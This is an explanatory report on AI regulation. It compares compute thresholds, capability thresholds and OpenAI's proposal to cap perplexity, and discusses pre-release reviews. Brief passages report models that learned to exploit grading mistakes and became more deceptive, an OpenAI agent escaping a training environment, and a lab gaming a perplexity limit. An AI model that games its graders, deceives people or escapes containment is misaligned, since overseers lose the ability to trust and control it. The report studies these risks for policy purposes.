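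Caputo argues that regulators therefore have to look beyond pretraining compute. He suggests more transparency from developers, and monitoring of data, the compute used to run models, and new algorithms. The EU can already act on evidence other than pretraining compute, since the Commission can designate a model because of its abilities. Caputo worries that officials have limited staff and first have to know which models to examine. Knowing which was easy when a handful of companies led the field and would be harder if many small ones could catch up.

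He also doubted that the Act's compute threshold would capture gains from reasoning without stretching its wording. The Act's preamble partly addresses this by counting fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data towards the total. The total still excludes the extra compute a model uses after release to think for longer.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and then use other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Leading labs also rarely use a more efficient method to train an equally good model with less compute. They usually train a better one with all the compute they have, so they stay above the threshold. Even Safe Superintelligence, which was founded to look for new ideas, is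 increasing its compute tenfold.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore still cover most frontier developers. It is much less likely to cover companies a year or two behind them, whose models may have abilities that worried regulators when frontier models first had them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI would also fail to cover a small company like this, because it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its strictest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

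### From compute to measured ability

The EU's threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP when the duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The labs have changed their policies more. The third version of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training whenever safeguards were not ready and relies more on regular public risk reports. One of its thresholds now concerns how fast AI research is moving, whatever the cause. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview combined many tests into one score to track capability over time.

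OpenAI also sets its thresholds by what a model can do. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI gave its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity to Astra, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier warned that Astra might reach this level, so it had some time to prepare stronger safeguards.

Thresholds of this kind still work when a lab finds a more efficient training method. But a lab can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so without a good forecast it may learn that a model is dangerous only after training it.

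### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that falls between compute and tests of ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that labs should compare their models by how well they do it. The usual measure is perplexity:

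$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

N is the number of tokens in a text the model was not trained on, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. The exponent is the loss from the scaling laws. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens.

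Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores, which are logarithms of perplexity, started at roughly 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and have since dropped below 0.8.

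On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on their post also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks this amounts to having no limits.

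### Which new ideas perplexity can detect

Perplexity would reflect the tenfold improvement in the earlier example. Models that predict text equally well get the same score regardless of how much compute was used to train them, so a lab could not use a better pretraining method to stay under the limit unnoticed.

Perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, including one of the most important recent ideas. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December in reply to Pachocki, gives Anthropic's own figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) lists the OpenAI models in Anthropic's comparison.

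| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

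In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if labs could no longer improve pretraining. He predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. At those rates, a 10-point gain would take about 17 months without pretraining improvements, instead of nine. The slowdown could be smaller, because labs would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

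Kaplan worries that effort would go into reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to exploit mistakes in how a program grades its work. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in this way also became more deceptive in other situations. A limit on perplexity could therefore push labs towards a riskier kind of training.

### How perplexity can mislead

Perplexity can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, while another treats the word as a single token with a probability of 25%. Both assign the whole word a 25% probability, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second a perplexity of 4. Researchers can correct for this by measuring perplexity per character, as long as labs agree on the text and the method.

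Differences in confidence are harder to correct. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity. A model that predicts nine tokens out of ten correctly, with 99% confidence, but gives the correct token for the tenth a probability of only 0.01%, would have a perplexity of about 2.5. A more cautious model that gets only seven right, with 60% confidence, and gives the other three correct tokens a probability of 30% each, would have a perplexity of about 2.1, which is the better score because lower perplexity is better.

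A lab could take advantage of such quirks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, and so has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one. Auditors would notice that trick, but a lab might have honest reasons to stop training models to predict the next token. Idea-led progress might bring a change as fundamental as a better training objective, and perplexity would then be a poor measure of the models it produced.

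Larsen and colleagues are also concerned about methods that labs discover but can't use while a limit is in force. If shared methods kept improving at the rate Mertens and colleagues estimated, a lab that broke the agreement after two years could train its next model as though it had about 7.5 times as much compute. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none if a reasonable third party ran it. They would like the limit to also restrict research on pretraining methods.

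### A forecast that failed in 2026

OpenAI's scores also show how quickly a steady trend can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Somebody who used the old trend to plan safeguards for the next fall of 0.022 would have allowed a year, but on the new trend that fall took about seven weeks.

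gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described the model that appeared around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is right, people inside OpenAI could probably have seen the change coming, while outsiders who relied on released models could not.

The change's effect on ability is less clear. OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small sample of its own code, and two broader indices of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A regulator watching perplexity would have missed the progress from reasoning models in 2024 and might have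 overestimated the progress of 2026.

### Would labs prepare earlier or later?

A lab that can't predict when a dangerous ability will arrive might prepare early in case it comes without warning. It might also keep putting off safety work because it has no deadline. A simple example with invented numbers shows that both can happen.

Suppose safeguards for a new AI ability take six months to build, and building or updating them costs $5 million a month. If the lab knows the ability will arrive in 25 months, it can start six months beforehand and spend $30 million. If the ability instead has a 4% chance of arriving each month, the average wait is still 25 months, but to be ready the lab has to start now and keep paying until the ability appears. This costs $125 million on average. Even then, there is a 22% chance that the ability arrives before the safeguards are finished.

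| What the lab would lose if it were unprepared | Arrival date known | Arrival unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Never prepares | Never prepares |
| $100 million | Starts in month 19 | Never prepares |
| $200 million | Starts in month 19 | Starts immediately |

Unpredictability makes a lab prepare earlier if it would lose more than about $160 million by being unprepared. A lab that would lose between $30 million and $160 million prepares only if it knows the date. Such a lab may intend to act when the danger is closer, but the chance stays at 4% month after month, so waiting always looks cheaper.

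In practice, labs often have some warning before a discovery leads to a dangerous model. If a new method helps only in very large training runs, the lab has to scale it up first and can test the model along the way. But a method that reduces the need for compute could produce a dangerous model in an ordinary experiment, before anyone had planned a test.

Labs can also choose safeguards that don't depend on knowing which ability will come next. Good security and isolated test environments help against many dangers, unlike a filter for questions about one kind of weapon. When progress is hard to forecast, general safeguards are a better use of resources.

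### Reviews before internal use and release

Some newer safety rules don't need a forecast because they apply whenever a lab wants to do something new with a model. For example, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

OpenAI has gone further and, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, divided a model's life into three stages: research, internal use and release. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments, without live internet access for frontier training. It reviews a model before staff may use it, then tests its alignment and monitors it closely while they do. It reviews the model again before release. After that, the safeguards also have to deal with misuse by customers.

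These reviews come too late for a model that becomes dangerous during training, as OpenAI learned when an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, therefore argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that other dangerous industries use, but admits that they are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

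A review can also lead a lab to prepare sooner. The lab in this section starts work immediately if being unprepared would cost it $160 million. If a review would really hold back a model that lacked safeguards, being unprepared would cost far more than that, since a three-month release delay cost a lab $2 billion to $4 billion in the earlier funding example. But OpenAI runs its own reviews, and its managers have a strong reason to approve the model to avoid the cost of a delay.
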